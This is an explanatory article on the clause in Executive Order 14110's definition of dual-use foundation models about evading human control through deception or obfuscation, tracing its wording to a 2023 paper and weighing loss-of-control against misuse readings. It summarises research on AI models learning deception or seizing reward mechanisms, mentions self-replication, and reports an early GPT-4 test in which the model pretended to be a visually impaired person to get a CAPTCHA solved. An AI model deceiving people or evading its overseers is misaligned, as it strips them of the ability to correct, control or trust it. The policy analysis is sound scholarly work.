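# The human-control evasion clause in Executive Order 14110's definition of dual-use foundation models

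## What was Executive Order 14110, and how did it define a dual-use foundation model?

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was a directive on artificial intelligence (AI) that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It set AI policy for most of the US federal government until President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Section 3(k) created a new legal category, the "dual-use foundation model", which roughly meant a large, general-purpose AI model that performs well at dangerous tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition gave three examples of such tasks. The first two concerned weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The third, the evasion clause, was "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Three months earlier,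 *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had described one of the dangerous abilities that future AI models might have in almost the same words.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to the departments and agencies of the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, though lawyers widely accept that the power exists. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, an order can have legal effect only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. In 1952, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from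 stopping production during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck the order down because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it.

A president can instruct the Commerce Department because it belongs to the executive branch, but he needs a law that authorizes him to impose requirements on a private company. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for the parts of Executive Order 14110 that applied to AI developers. This 1950 statute gives the president certain powers over industry for national defense, including the power to demand information. Trump had used the same statute in April 2020 in an order meant to keep meat and poultry plants running during the COVID-19 pandemic.

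An executive order also cannot authorize spending beyond what Congress has appropriated. Biden's order left independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, out of its definition of "agency", so in places it only encouraged them to act. Under Section 13, the order created no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government.

Executive orders are also easy to undo, since a president can revoke those of earlier presidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of George H. W. Bush's 1992 order requiring federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the policy in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009.

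### What this order set out to do

Executive Order 14110 fills 36 pages of the Federal Register (2023), the government's official daily journal. Biden organized it around eight principles, which covered AI safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers as jobs change, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad.

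Most of the order assigns officials tasks, many with deadlines. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks. The Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether AI models could produce outputs that pose nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Defense and Homeland Security departments each had to run a pilot project that used AI to find and fix flaws in government software. A new White House AI Council, with 28 named officials as members, was to coordinate the work.

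The order used the term "dual-use foundation model" mainly in its part on safety and security. The definition determined which models other provisions covered, but imposed no obligations itself. The main ones required companies to report to the Commerce Department and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards laboratory, to produce guidance on testing.

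### The five elements of the definition

Section 3(k) consists of a long sentence and a short one. The long sentence sets five conditions, all of which a model must meet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that collected the companies' reports, later copied the definition into a proposed regulation, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). BIS labeled the conditions A to E and kept the evasion clause's wording.

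The definition covers AI models, which the order distinguishes from AI systems. A model is the component that turns inputs into outputs using computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques. A system is any software, hardware or tool that operates wholly or partly using AI. A chatbot on a website is a system, and the definition applies to the model it runs on.

Most of the definition's technical language comes from academic computer science. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in the Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, coined the term "foundation model" for any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to many tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and serves as a common base on which others build more specialized products. *Representation Potentials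 of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes foundation models by the same features of breadth, self-supervision and adaptability. Biden's order kept those features and added two conditions, on size and on danger.

The first condition is that the model was trained on broad data, meaning it learned from large and varied collections of examples, such as text from across the internet, rather than from records of one kind. This condition excludes some dangerous software. Anderljung and colleagues mention a drug-discovery system that researchers set to look for poisons, which generated more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. Such a narrow tool would probably fall outside Section 3(k), even though it can identify lethal chemicals.

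The second condition, self-supervision, concerns how the model learns. In older methods, people labeled each example by hand, which is expensive and so limits how much data a developer can use. With self-supervision, the training program hides a piece of the raw data and has the model predict it. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a sentence about sprouts with one word missing. The program compares the prediction with the real word, adjusts the model slightly, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. In a common variant, the model predicts the next word from the words before it.

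Section 3(k) requires only that a model "generally" uses self-supervised training. In the Stanford definition, the word means that most foundation models learn this way. The order applies it to a single model, where it presumably means that the model can also be trained in other ways. That reading fits ordinary practice, in which developers follow self-supervised training with further stages, such as one where people rate the model's answers.

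Third, the model must contain at least tens of billions of parameters, though the order gives no exact figure. Parameters, which the order also calls "model weights", are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. Weights matter to regulators because anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. OpenAI's language model GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and would have been far too small. Its successor GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion and would have met this condition easily.

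The fourth condition is that the model applies across a wide range of contexts, which restates the adaptability in the Stanford definition. Developers can adapt a foundation model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. Often a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language, is enough. GPT-3 could do a passable job on many tasks it had not been explicitly trained for.

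Many useful and harmless models meet those four conditions. The fifth singles out those that worried the government. A model meets it if it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit", a high level of performance at tasks that seriously endanger security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The first half of that phrase covers what a model can already do. The second covers what it could do after a little more work by its developer or anyone else who can change it, so a model may qualify before anybody has seen it do anything dangerous. A technical reason for this wording is that abilities can appear in large models without anyone having designed or anticipated them, as Bommasani and colleagues stress.

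The definitions section has 33 entries, but none specifies how broad "broad" data must be, how easy a modification must be to count as "easily" done, or what level of performance is "high", so two competent engineers could disagree about whether a given model qualified. For reporting, the order used the amount of computation that went into training, which is easier to measure.

### The three examples and the safeguards sentence

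After the fifth condition come the words "such as by" and the three examples. In slightly shortened form, they are:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in software, against a wide range of targets;
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

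The words "such as" make these three risks examples, so a model that posed a serious risk in some other way could also qualify. Because the three are joined by "or", a model could qualify under the evasion clause without matching the other two, provided that it also met the four conditions on data, training method, size and breadth. A model below the size threshold would have fallen outside the definition, however well it could deceive its overseers.

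The order does not define any of the main words in the evasion clause. In ordinary usage, control of a system means being able to direct, correct or stop it, while oversight means watching and checking what it does. Deception means causing someone to believe something false. Obfuscation means making something hard to see or understand, which can be done without saying anything false. The drafters also used the unusual phrase "permitting the evasion", where they could have written "able to evade", and did not name who or what does the evading. The first example in the definition, by contrast, specifies non-experts.

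Under the last sentence of Section 3(k), models meet the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards." Developers commonly train a model to refuse dangerous requests or put filters between it and the public, but these measures do not exempt the model. The definition depends on what the underlying model can do, whether or not an ordinary customer can reach that ability. This fits with the phrase about easy modification, because someone who holds the weights may be able to remove refusals that fine-tuning added.

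Finding out what a model could do without its safeguards requires testing. The order calls this AI red-teaming and defines it as an organized search for weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer. Red teams act as adversaries and might, for example, try to persuade a model to help with a weapon. They also look for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which can occur without a malicious user.

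### Why "dual-use"?

The term "dual-use" comes from export control, the law restricting the transfer of sensitive goods, software and know-how to other countries. A dual-use item has both civilian and military applications, like a precision machine tool that can shape parts for cars or missiles. BIS administers the US controls on such items and proposed the AI reporting rule of 2024. In that proposal, BIS wrote that makers of aircraft and tanks already used AI models to improve maneuverability and accuracy, and that makers of signals-intelligence equipment used them to filter out noise.

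Biden's order never defines "dual-use" separately, and Section 3(k) contains no test of military usefulness. A model qualifies because of the dangerous tasks it can perform. The borrowed term fits the first two examples well enough, since knowledge of chemistry can help a drug company or a poisoner, and finding software flaws can help a defender or an attacker. It fits the evasion clause less well, because escaping human oversight by deception is not obviously the military application of a civilian skill.

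### Main dates

- **July 2023:** Anderljung and colleagues publish *Frontier AI Regulation*, with its close parallel to the evasion clause.
- **October 30, 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **January 26, 2024:** BIS issues a mandatory survey to companies that it has identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.
- **September 11, 2024:** BIS publishes its proposed reporting rule, which would make the reports quarterly.
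- **January 20, 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It creates a different category, the "covered frontier model", which depends on a model's cyber capabilities, and a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to such models.

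## Where did the wording of the clause come from?

The evasion clause very probably comes from a line in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Anderljung and colleagues published on July 6, 2023, almost four months before Biden signed the order. No drafter of the order appears to have published an account of how the phrase got into Section 3(k), so the evidence comes from comparing the texts and from what other people were telling the White House that summer.

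### The two lists of dangers

The paper is about "frontier AI models", which it defines as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It gives four examples of such abilities. The table lists them beside the order's three, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *EO 14110* (2024).

| Danger | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
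|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons" | Substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Disinformation | "Producing and propagating highly persuasive, individually tailored, multi-modal disinformation with minimal user instruction" | No equivalent |
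| Cyberattacks | "Harnessing unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm" | "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many potential targets |
| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |

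The last row is the most striking. Seven of the paper's nine words reappear in the executive order, unchanged and in the same sequence. An eighth, "evading", has become the noun "evasion", and "and" has become "or". Both texts use the clumsy phrase "through means of", where most writers would put "through" or "by means of". The item also comes last in both lists.

These small changes widen the clause. With "or", either deception or obfuscation alone is enough. Adding "or oversight" extends the clause to a model that people can still switch off but can no longer properly check. "Permitting" does not specify who does the evading, whereas in the paper it is clearly the model.

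The weapons example changed more. Anderljung and colleagues described a novice making a new biological or chemical weapon. The order also covers acquiring or using a weapon, including an existing one, and adds radiological and nuclear weapons. Under its wording, a model need only make the task substantially easier for a novice, not take them all the way to a weapon.

The order's definition dropped personalized disinformation. One guess is that the drafters thought it belonged elsewhere, since another part of the order dealt with labeling and detecting AI-generated content. Another is that they wanted to keep political speech out of a national-security definition.

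Other parts of Section 3(k) resemble the paper, but they are weaker evidence. Both texts use the Stanford report's description of a foundation model, which the drafters could have taken from Stanford directly. The paper also covers models that "could" have dangerous abilities, including a foundation model that could become severely dangerous if fine-tuned, which is close to the order's "could be easily modified to exhibit". The paper's definition does not include the order's minimum of tens of billions of parameters. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, later pointed out that AI researchers generally use "foundation model" without a minimum.

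### What the paper's authors meant by it

Each of the four examples has a footnote. The one on evading control describes AI systems that might come to have "the ability and the propensity to deceive their users" and could be extremely hard to control. It calls dismissing this possibility rash, but does not claim that models were heading that way. It adds that some researchers thought such systems might be the default result of current training methods.

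Propensity here means a tendency to deceive, not just the ability to. The order doesn't use this word or a similar one, which affects how to read the clause.

The research behind the footnote was nearly all theoretical. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, which the footnote cites, argues that a highly capable system trained by today's methods could learn to act deceptively because deception earns it higher reward. For example, if a system learns from people's ratings of its answers, and the raters cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, training will reward both.

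In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that, under certain assumptions, an advanced system that learns its goal from rewards would try to take over whatever delivers them. Such a system cannot tell from the data alone whether people want it to do the task or want the reward signal itself to be high. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines step by step whether capable systems with badly chosen goals would seek power over people. The footnote also cites a framework by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika for analyzing extreme risks from AI research, and the Wikipedia articles on two popular books, *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem*.

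For biological and chemical weapons, the paper cited experiments. One involved the drug-discovery system that generated thousands of toxic molecules. Another involved a language-model agent, connected to a remotely controlled laboratory, that was in some cases willing to plan and carry out workable syntheses of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. For cyberattacks, the paper cited models that already helped people write and debug code. It offered no comparable evidence for evading human control, which was the most speculative item on the list in mid-2023. The paper also said that no deployed model yet appeared to have any of the four abilities at a severely dangerous level.

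### A definition its authors thought too vague for law

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their list was too imprecise to use as a definition in regulation, and they looked for a better one in Appendix A.

Their main difficulty was that a company needs to know before it trains a model whether rules on training will apply, but a model's abilities only become apparent during or after training. There was no rigorous way to predict them. "Broad" data is also hard to define, because many collections fall somewhere between a large body of internet text, which is clearly broad, and a set of weather records, which clearly is not.

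The appendix considers several ways around this. An expert regulator could maintain and revise a list of dangerous abilities, but it might keep adding to the list and overburden developers. Lawmakers could tell the regulator what to consider, such as the probability and scale of harm, but estimating these would be difficult and contentious. Another approach would exempt any model that experts expected to be weaker than one already shown to be safe. But a new algorithm or better data could make a seemingly weaker model more dangerous than its predecessor.

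The simplest option was to count the computation used in training. The paper suggested, as an example, 10^26 floating-point operations, or a hundred trillion trillion steps of arithmetic, and estimated that the computing alone would cost about $100 million or more. A developer can calculate the figure before training, and anyone who can afford such a training run can probably also afford to comply with the rules. The paper also proposed using the same number as an exemption threshold, so that universities and small companies below it would know the rules did not apply to them.

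Anderljung and colleagues saw two problems with the computation threshold. First, as algorithms improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model, so increasingly dangerous models would fall below the threshold. They suggested lowering it as algorithms improved. Second, a developer could release a model just below the threshold for anyone to download, and somebody else could train it further. Anderljung and colleagues made no definite recommendation.

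Biden's order combined the two approaches. Section 3(k) contains the kind of list of abilities that the paper described as too imprecise for binding rules, while the reporting requirements set a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models.

The 10^26 figure is much weaker evidence of borrowing than the phrase about deception, because other people were using it too. Jeff Alstott, who worked at the research organization RAND and had previously served at the White House science office and the National Security Council, proposed it to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). He described 10^26 operations as several times more than anyone had used for an AI system. Two people could easily have independently chosen a round number just above the computation used for the largest existing model.

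### Who wrote the paper

The paper has 24 authors. Eight listed an AI company or its research arm as an affiliation: Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield at OpenAI, Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho at Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, and Sara Hooker at Cohere For AI. Yonadav Shavit of Harvard contributed while working as an independent contractor for OpenAI.

The other 15 came from universities, think tanks, nonprofits and a law firm. Markus Anderljung, the first-named author, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research group in Oxford, and was also affiliated with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Anton Korinek, the other corresponding author, was an economist at the University of Virginia and the Brookings Institution.

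Some contributors wrote or edited the paper, while others commented on drafts or attended a workshop. According to a note on the first page, listed contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper therefore doesn't show who came up with the phrase about deception and obfuscation, or whether that person worked for an AI company.

One of the paper's authors, Tantum Collins, had recently worked in government. According to GovAI's *Tantum Collins*, a short profile, he handled AI and national security at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after working as a researcher at DeepMind. A later biography, Penguin Random House's *Tantum Collins*, adds that he handled AI issues at Biden's National Security Council, but gives no dates and does not mention the order. His career shows a connection between the paper's authors and White House staff, but not that he carried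 the phrase from one to the other.

### Other possible sources

On July 21, 2023, two weeks after the paper appeared, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to red-team their models for several dangers, including that AI might lower barriers to entry for people seeking to develop, design, acquire or use weapons, and that it might help people discover and exploit software vulnerabilities. The order's weapons and cyber examples are closer to those commitments than to the paper.

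The commitments are a poor match for the evasion clause. Their nearest item is the capacity of models to make copies of themselves, or "self-replicate". A model that copied itself onto other computers might well escape human control, but it could do so without deceiving anyone. The order also mentions self-replication separately, among the test results that companies had to report. Since the commitments cannot account for the evasion clause, the drafters seem to have worked from more than one text.

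The wording may also have come from responses to a public consultation. In May 2023 the White House science office asked for advice on national priorities for AI, and CNAS experts replied on July 20. Their paper, *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence" Request for Information* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023), named three areas in which advanced models might threaten national security: scientific research with military uses, cyber operations, and "deception/persuasion operations". The third sounds like the evasion clause but refers to propaganda and manipulation, in which states or other groups use AI to influence the public.

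One example from Fist and colleagues comes close to the order's meaning of "deception". In a test, an early version of GPT-4 had to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model pretended to be a person with impaired vision. Fist and colleagues presented this as evidence of persuasive ability. Elsewhere they recommended tests robust enough to catch a model that deliberately deceives its evaluators, but they did not include such deception in their three areas of risk. Timothy Fist also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, so within two weeks he put his name to documents that used "deception" in both senses.

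*National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), GovAI's response to the same consultation, mentioned the paper by name to the science office on July 7. Its own examples of dangerous abilities were manipulating people, discovering cyber vulnerabilities and developing biological weapons, and did not include evading human control. A White House official who read only the submission would not have found the phrase, but would have known to look in the paper.

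The idea, though not the wording, dates back to at least May 2023, when Toby Shevlane and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They recommended testing models for dangerous abilities, including deception, which they listed separately from persuasion, and the ability to spread copies of themselves. Anderljung, Leung, Whittlestone and others worked on both this paper and *Frontier AI Regulation*, and the CNAS and GovAI submissions both cited Shevlane's paper. But its entry on deception describes the skills needed to make people believe false things and doesn't link them to human control, whereas *Frontier AI Regulation* and the order both make that link.

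### What the match proves

Two groups would be unlikely to independently choose "human control", "through means of", "deception" and "obfuscation" in that order, so the match is good evidence that the texts are connected. The paper was published first, so the simplest explanation is that someone involved in the order copied the line and edited it. Alternatively, both texts may have drawn on an earlier document, such as an unpublished memo, or one person may have suggested similar words to both groups.

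The drafters' intent is much harder to establish. People who borrow a phrase do not necessarily adopt the footnote attached to it, and the edits suggest that someone thought about the wording. A match in one example also does not show that the rest of the definition came from the paper.

The people who wrote the paper had good reason to claim credit for the borrowing if they knew of it. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* cites testimony to the House and Senate and an international scientific report on AI safety as signs of the paper's influence, but does not mention the order's definition there. Anderljung and Korinek, writing in Lawfare after Biden signed the order, welcomed its reporting requirement for models above 10^26 operations.

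The best-documented outside contribution to the order came from RAND. In a letter of September 13, 2024, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz asked RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to explain its role. Cruz cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, which contains the reporting requirements. RAND's spokesperson had described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

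Cruz also wrote that the order adopted all six recommendations that Alstott had made to the Senate. This is an overstatement, because Alstott wanted independent assessments that could lead to holding back unsafe models, and the order only required developers to report. RAND's part in Section 4 also does not explain the evasion clause, which is in Section 3. Alstott had warned senators about biological, cyber and nuclear weapons and about "progressively more general intelligence", but not about deception or evading control. Cruz did not mention the evasion clause either.

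### The objection about industry influence

Cruz's larger complaint was that people close to the big AI companies had written rules that would protect those companies from competition. He noted that Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and that RAND had received $16 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI risks. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, was also GovAI's largest funder. It is financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

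Two weeks before Biden signed the order, Fortune (2023) summarized another Politico investigation, which found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Other critics were less concerned about competition and feared that these fellows would draw attention to long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. Of the order's three examples, the evasion clause fits that criticism best, because it had the least to do with what AI models were known to be doing in 2023.

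Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, had previously worked at a Georgetown University research center that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. In response to the charge of outside influence, he told the Washington Examiner that he had kept strictly to the law and ethics requirements, and that he took direction only from Biden and the president's senior aides. The article, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), was mainly about hiring and chip export controls, not the order's definition. It also noted that donors often support people who already agree with them, in which case a grant does not show who influenced whom.

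Anderljung and colleagues had themselves warned that, because much of the expertise on the most advanced models is inside private companies, rules based on it risk being "biased towards pro-industry positions". They wanted governments to consult academics and civil society in detail before acting on any of their proposals. Those proposals included outside scrutiny, government enforcement and possibly licenses for companies that employed some of the group, with exemptions for small developers. Such rules can still favor large firms, which can more easily afford to comply. But the evasion clause by itself gave OpenAI or Google no obvious advantage over a competitor, and nobody has produced evidence that a company asked for it.

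## What did the clause mean, and who was supposed to be doing the evading?

The evasion clause does not name an evader, so people can read it as being about either loss of control or misuse. Loss of control means that a model deceives the people in charge of it, so that they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. Misuse here means that a person uses a model to hide something from people with authority over them, such as inspectors or the police. The drafters probably had loss of control in mind, and NTIA, the telecommunications agency, read the clause that way in 2024, but the wording is loose enough to cover misuse too.

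### Testing the two readings against the text

The word "permitting" seems to favor the misuse reading, because to permit something usually means to let somebody else do it. A drafter worried about a runaway model could have kept "evading human control" from the 2023 paper. But the drafters may have changed the wording only for grammatical reasons. The three examples in Section 3(k) describe how tasks pose a serious risk, and a task can permit the evasion of human control but cannot itself evade it. That would be true whether the evader was a model or a person.

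The adjective "human" suggests that the clause is about loss of control over AI. A company that hides a laboratory from inspectors is evading government oversight, but people wouldn't normally call that "human" oversight, since everyone involved is human. In writing about AI, the word usually distinguishes people from machines. The survey *AI Deception* (2023), for example, recommends designing deceptive AI systems "to allow effective human oversight".

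The two examples before the clause support the misuse reading. The first is about non-experts who want weapons, and the second is about cyberattacks, which usually have a human attacker. Courts often interpret an unclear item in a list by looking at its neighbors, a principle called *noscitur a sociis*. But the cyber example does not mention an attacker, and a model that finds and exploits software flaws automatically might not need one. Anderljung and colleagues had also put both kinds of danger in one list, because they were concerned with severe harm from "misuse or accident".

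The best evidence for the misuse reading is the sentence on safeguards, which says a model qualifies even if its developer has added protections to stop "users from taking advantage of the relevant unsafe capabilities". A user can take advantage of a model's knowledge of nerve agents, but it is harder to see how a user could take advantage of a model that escapes the user's control. Still, the sentence only prevents developers from avoiding the definition by adding safeguards. It does not require every dangerous ability to be one that a user could exploit.

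Other parts of the order show that the drafters were thinking about more than misuse. In the Federal Register text, the definition of red-teaming lists undesirable behavior separately from misuse, and companies had to test for self-replication, which a model might do without anyone wanting it to.

The clause more likely refers to evasion by the model than by people, because its probable source, the 2023 paper, describes a model evading control. If the drafters had wanted the line to warn about human wrongdoers instead, they could easily have named them.

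### How officials and commentators read it

The closest thing to an official explanation is a footnote in the *Glossary* of NTIA's July 2024 report on models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA wrote that the clause "refers to the as-yet speculative risk that AI systems will evade human control", and gave deception, obfuscation and self-replication as examples of how they might do so. This is somewhat broader than the clause itself, which covers only evasion through deception or obfuscation.

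NTIA thought harm from loss of control would probably require abilities beyond those of any known system, and more permissions and resources than people then gave to AI. Agents, meaning AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. NTIA cited a Georgetown explainer from earlier that year, according to which language-model agents had succeeded at playing Minecraft but were mostly too unreliable for real-life use. Researchers were often trying to get them to do narrower tasks, such as booking flights. NTIA concluded that its report could not yet "meaningfully discuss these risks in greater depth".

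People can also contribute to the danger, according to the footnote. Someone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, customize it, and run it with more permissions than the developer intended. That person might make a loss of control more likely without wanting to deceive anyone.

NTIA's explanation had no legal force. The agency was advising on open models, while BIS collected the companies' reports. But both belong to the Commerce Department, which the order made responsible for the reporting requirements, so the footnote is better evidence of the government's understanding than an outsider's guess.

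Another part of the department used similar words to describe misuse that same month. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute, was a draft guide to stopping people from deliberately using models to cause harm. The institute included the risk that models will "aid deception and obfuscation" in its opening list of misuses, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery. This looks like the evasion clause reworded to describe something a malicious person does. But the phrase doesn't mention human control or oversight, so it might simply refer to fraud or propaganda. When the institute told developers which known misuse risks to consider, it repeated the other items and left this one out.

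The institute removed the phrase from the opening list of its second draft, also titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). A new footnote excluded "accidental AI harms to public safety", which presumably include a model slipping out of its developer's control. Both drafts quoted the evasion clause in full as part of the definition. If the clause refers to loss of control, both drafts quoted a danger that their advice did not address.

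Scholars at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) and two other Stanford groups asked for similar guidance on risks other than misuse. Anderljung, the first-named author of the 2023 paper, and Chan commented on the first draft and asked NIST to specify what counts as a dual-use foundation model.

Paul Scharre, the director of studies at CNAS, commented on the clause three days after Biden signed the order, in CNAS's annotated copy, *NOTEWORTHY* (2023). He called all three dangers (weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control) "somewhat speculative", whereas NTIA's glossary applied "speculative" only to the evasion clause. He added that the best models already showed early signs of abilities that suggested future systems could pose these dangers. He did not address who would do the evading.

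Legal commentators were more interested in how to apply the definition. Days after the signing, the law firm Covington saw "some ambiguity" in how the government would decide which models qualified, and advised companies to ask for guidance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, contrasts the definition's "subjective evaluations of model characteristics" with the simple compute threshold. Neither commentary's discussion of the definition specifies who would be doing the evading.

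*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), which proposes regulating AI agents according to how independently they operate, comes closer to taking a position. It quotes the order's definition but replaces the weapons and cyber examples with an ellipsis, keeping only the evasion clause. That choice makes most sense if the clause is about systems acting on their own.

### Must a model be inclined to deceive?

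Section 3(k) refers to "high levels of performance at tasks", so it concerns a model's ability to deceive rather than its inclination to. A model that could fool its overseers when told to would qualify, even if it never tried to otherwise. The definition would not cover a model that kept trying to fool them but always got caught, although many people would find that model more alarming.

Anderljung and colleagues recommended that developers assess both a model's dangerous abilities and its controllability, but the order's drafters kept only ability in the definition. *AI Deception* likewise recommends that policymakers regulate systems "capable of deception", whether or not they are prone to it.

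*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a way for developers to warn the government early about dangerous abilities and uses the order's three examples as its starting definition. It suggests that developers could also report worrying model features other than capabilities, such as a propensity to cause extreme harm. That suggestion would hardly be necessary if the order's definition already covered propensity.

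One practical reason to consider ability alone is that testers can measure how well a model does a task, but its inclinations may change with the circumstances. As Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, researchers already knew that models can behave differently in testing and in real use. A model that behaved honestly throughout its tests might not do so afterward.

An ability test could cover too much, because many general-purpose models can write a persuasive lie if a user asks for one. If that were enough, the clause would hardly distinguish one advanced model from another. Fooling alert overseers who have logs and other ways to check is much harder. The phrase "high levels of performance" suggests that the drafters meant something closer to that, though they did not specify the level.

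### What counts as an easy modification?

The phrase "could be easily modified" makes the distinction between ability and inclination less important. If a model can deceive its overseers but has no tendency to do so, a little extra training might add the tendency. In that case, the model would meet the definition even before anyone had modified it.

In his CNAS comments, Scharre explained the phrase by comparing costs. Training a foundation model can take thousands of advanced chips and tens of millions of dollars, while modifying one, for instance to remove its refusals, may take only a few hundred dollars. This explanation fits the weapons and cyber examples best, because removing a refusal exposes an ability the model already has. A model that lacks the planning skill to escape supervision might need far more work.

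The definition also might not cover a model that becomes dangerous only when given new tools. An operator who connects a model to a company's email and servers greatly increases what it can do without changing its weights. Anderljung and colleagues listed such tool use alongside fine-tuning as a way to unlock new abilities after release. But the definition covers models, not systems, and on a strict reading the operator has modified only the system.

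### Whose control or oversight?

The order does not specify whether "human control or oversight" belongs to the developer, the user or the government. On the loss-of-control reading, the developer is the most obvious candidate, because it can retrain a model or withdraw it from service. A California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required a specific form of developer control. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* notes that, before training a covered model, developers would have had to be able to carry out "a full shutdown".

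Users also exercise control when they give a model instructions, and Anderljung and colleagues wrote specifically about systems that deceive their users. But a user and a developer may want different things. If a user tells a model to hide the user's activity from the developer's monitoring and the model succeeds, the developer loses oversight while the user remains in control. This case has features of both readings because the model does the deceiving, but on a person's behalf.

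Once a developer has published an open model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or see how people use them. The developer has given up control rather than lost it through deception. Only the person running a copy is still in a position to control it, and the clause could apply if the model deceived that person.

Government oversight fits the misuse reading more naturally, since agencies usually oversee people and companies. That reading would still exclude most ordinary dishonesty, such as using a model to hide unpaid parking fines, because the definition requires a serious risk to security, the economy, health or safety.

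### What separates deception from obfuscation?

The clause combines a result, the evasion of human control or oversight, with the means of achieving it, deception or obfuscation. Either can occur without the other. In its suggestions for a better definition, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* puts deception under "social engineering", with persuasion and manipulation, and lists autonomy separately, including long-term planning and the ability to copy itself and adapt. A model could be very good at helping a con artist without being able to act alone. People can lose control of something that deceives nobody, such as a dangerous germ that escapes from a laboratory.

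Obfuscation is harder to define. A model might obfuscate by burying an important fact in thousands of pages of accurate but irrelevant detail, but whether obfuscation has to serve a purpose is less clear. Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network arrives at its answers, and if that alone counted as obfuscation, nearly every large model would match the clause. The words "evasion" and "through means of" suggest a narrower meaning, in which the obscurity must be what allows the model, or someone using it, to avoid control.

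### Is the clause an example or a condition?

These disputes matter less than they would if the list were closed, because the words "such as by" introduce examples. Covington's summary quotes the definition only up to those words, omitting all three examples, and still contains the whole legal test. NTIA's addition of self-replication therefore barely changed which models the definition covered.

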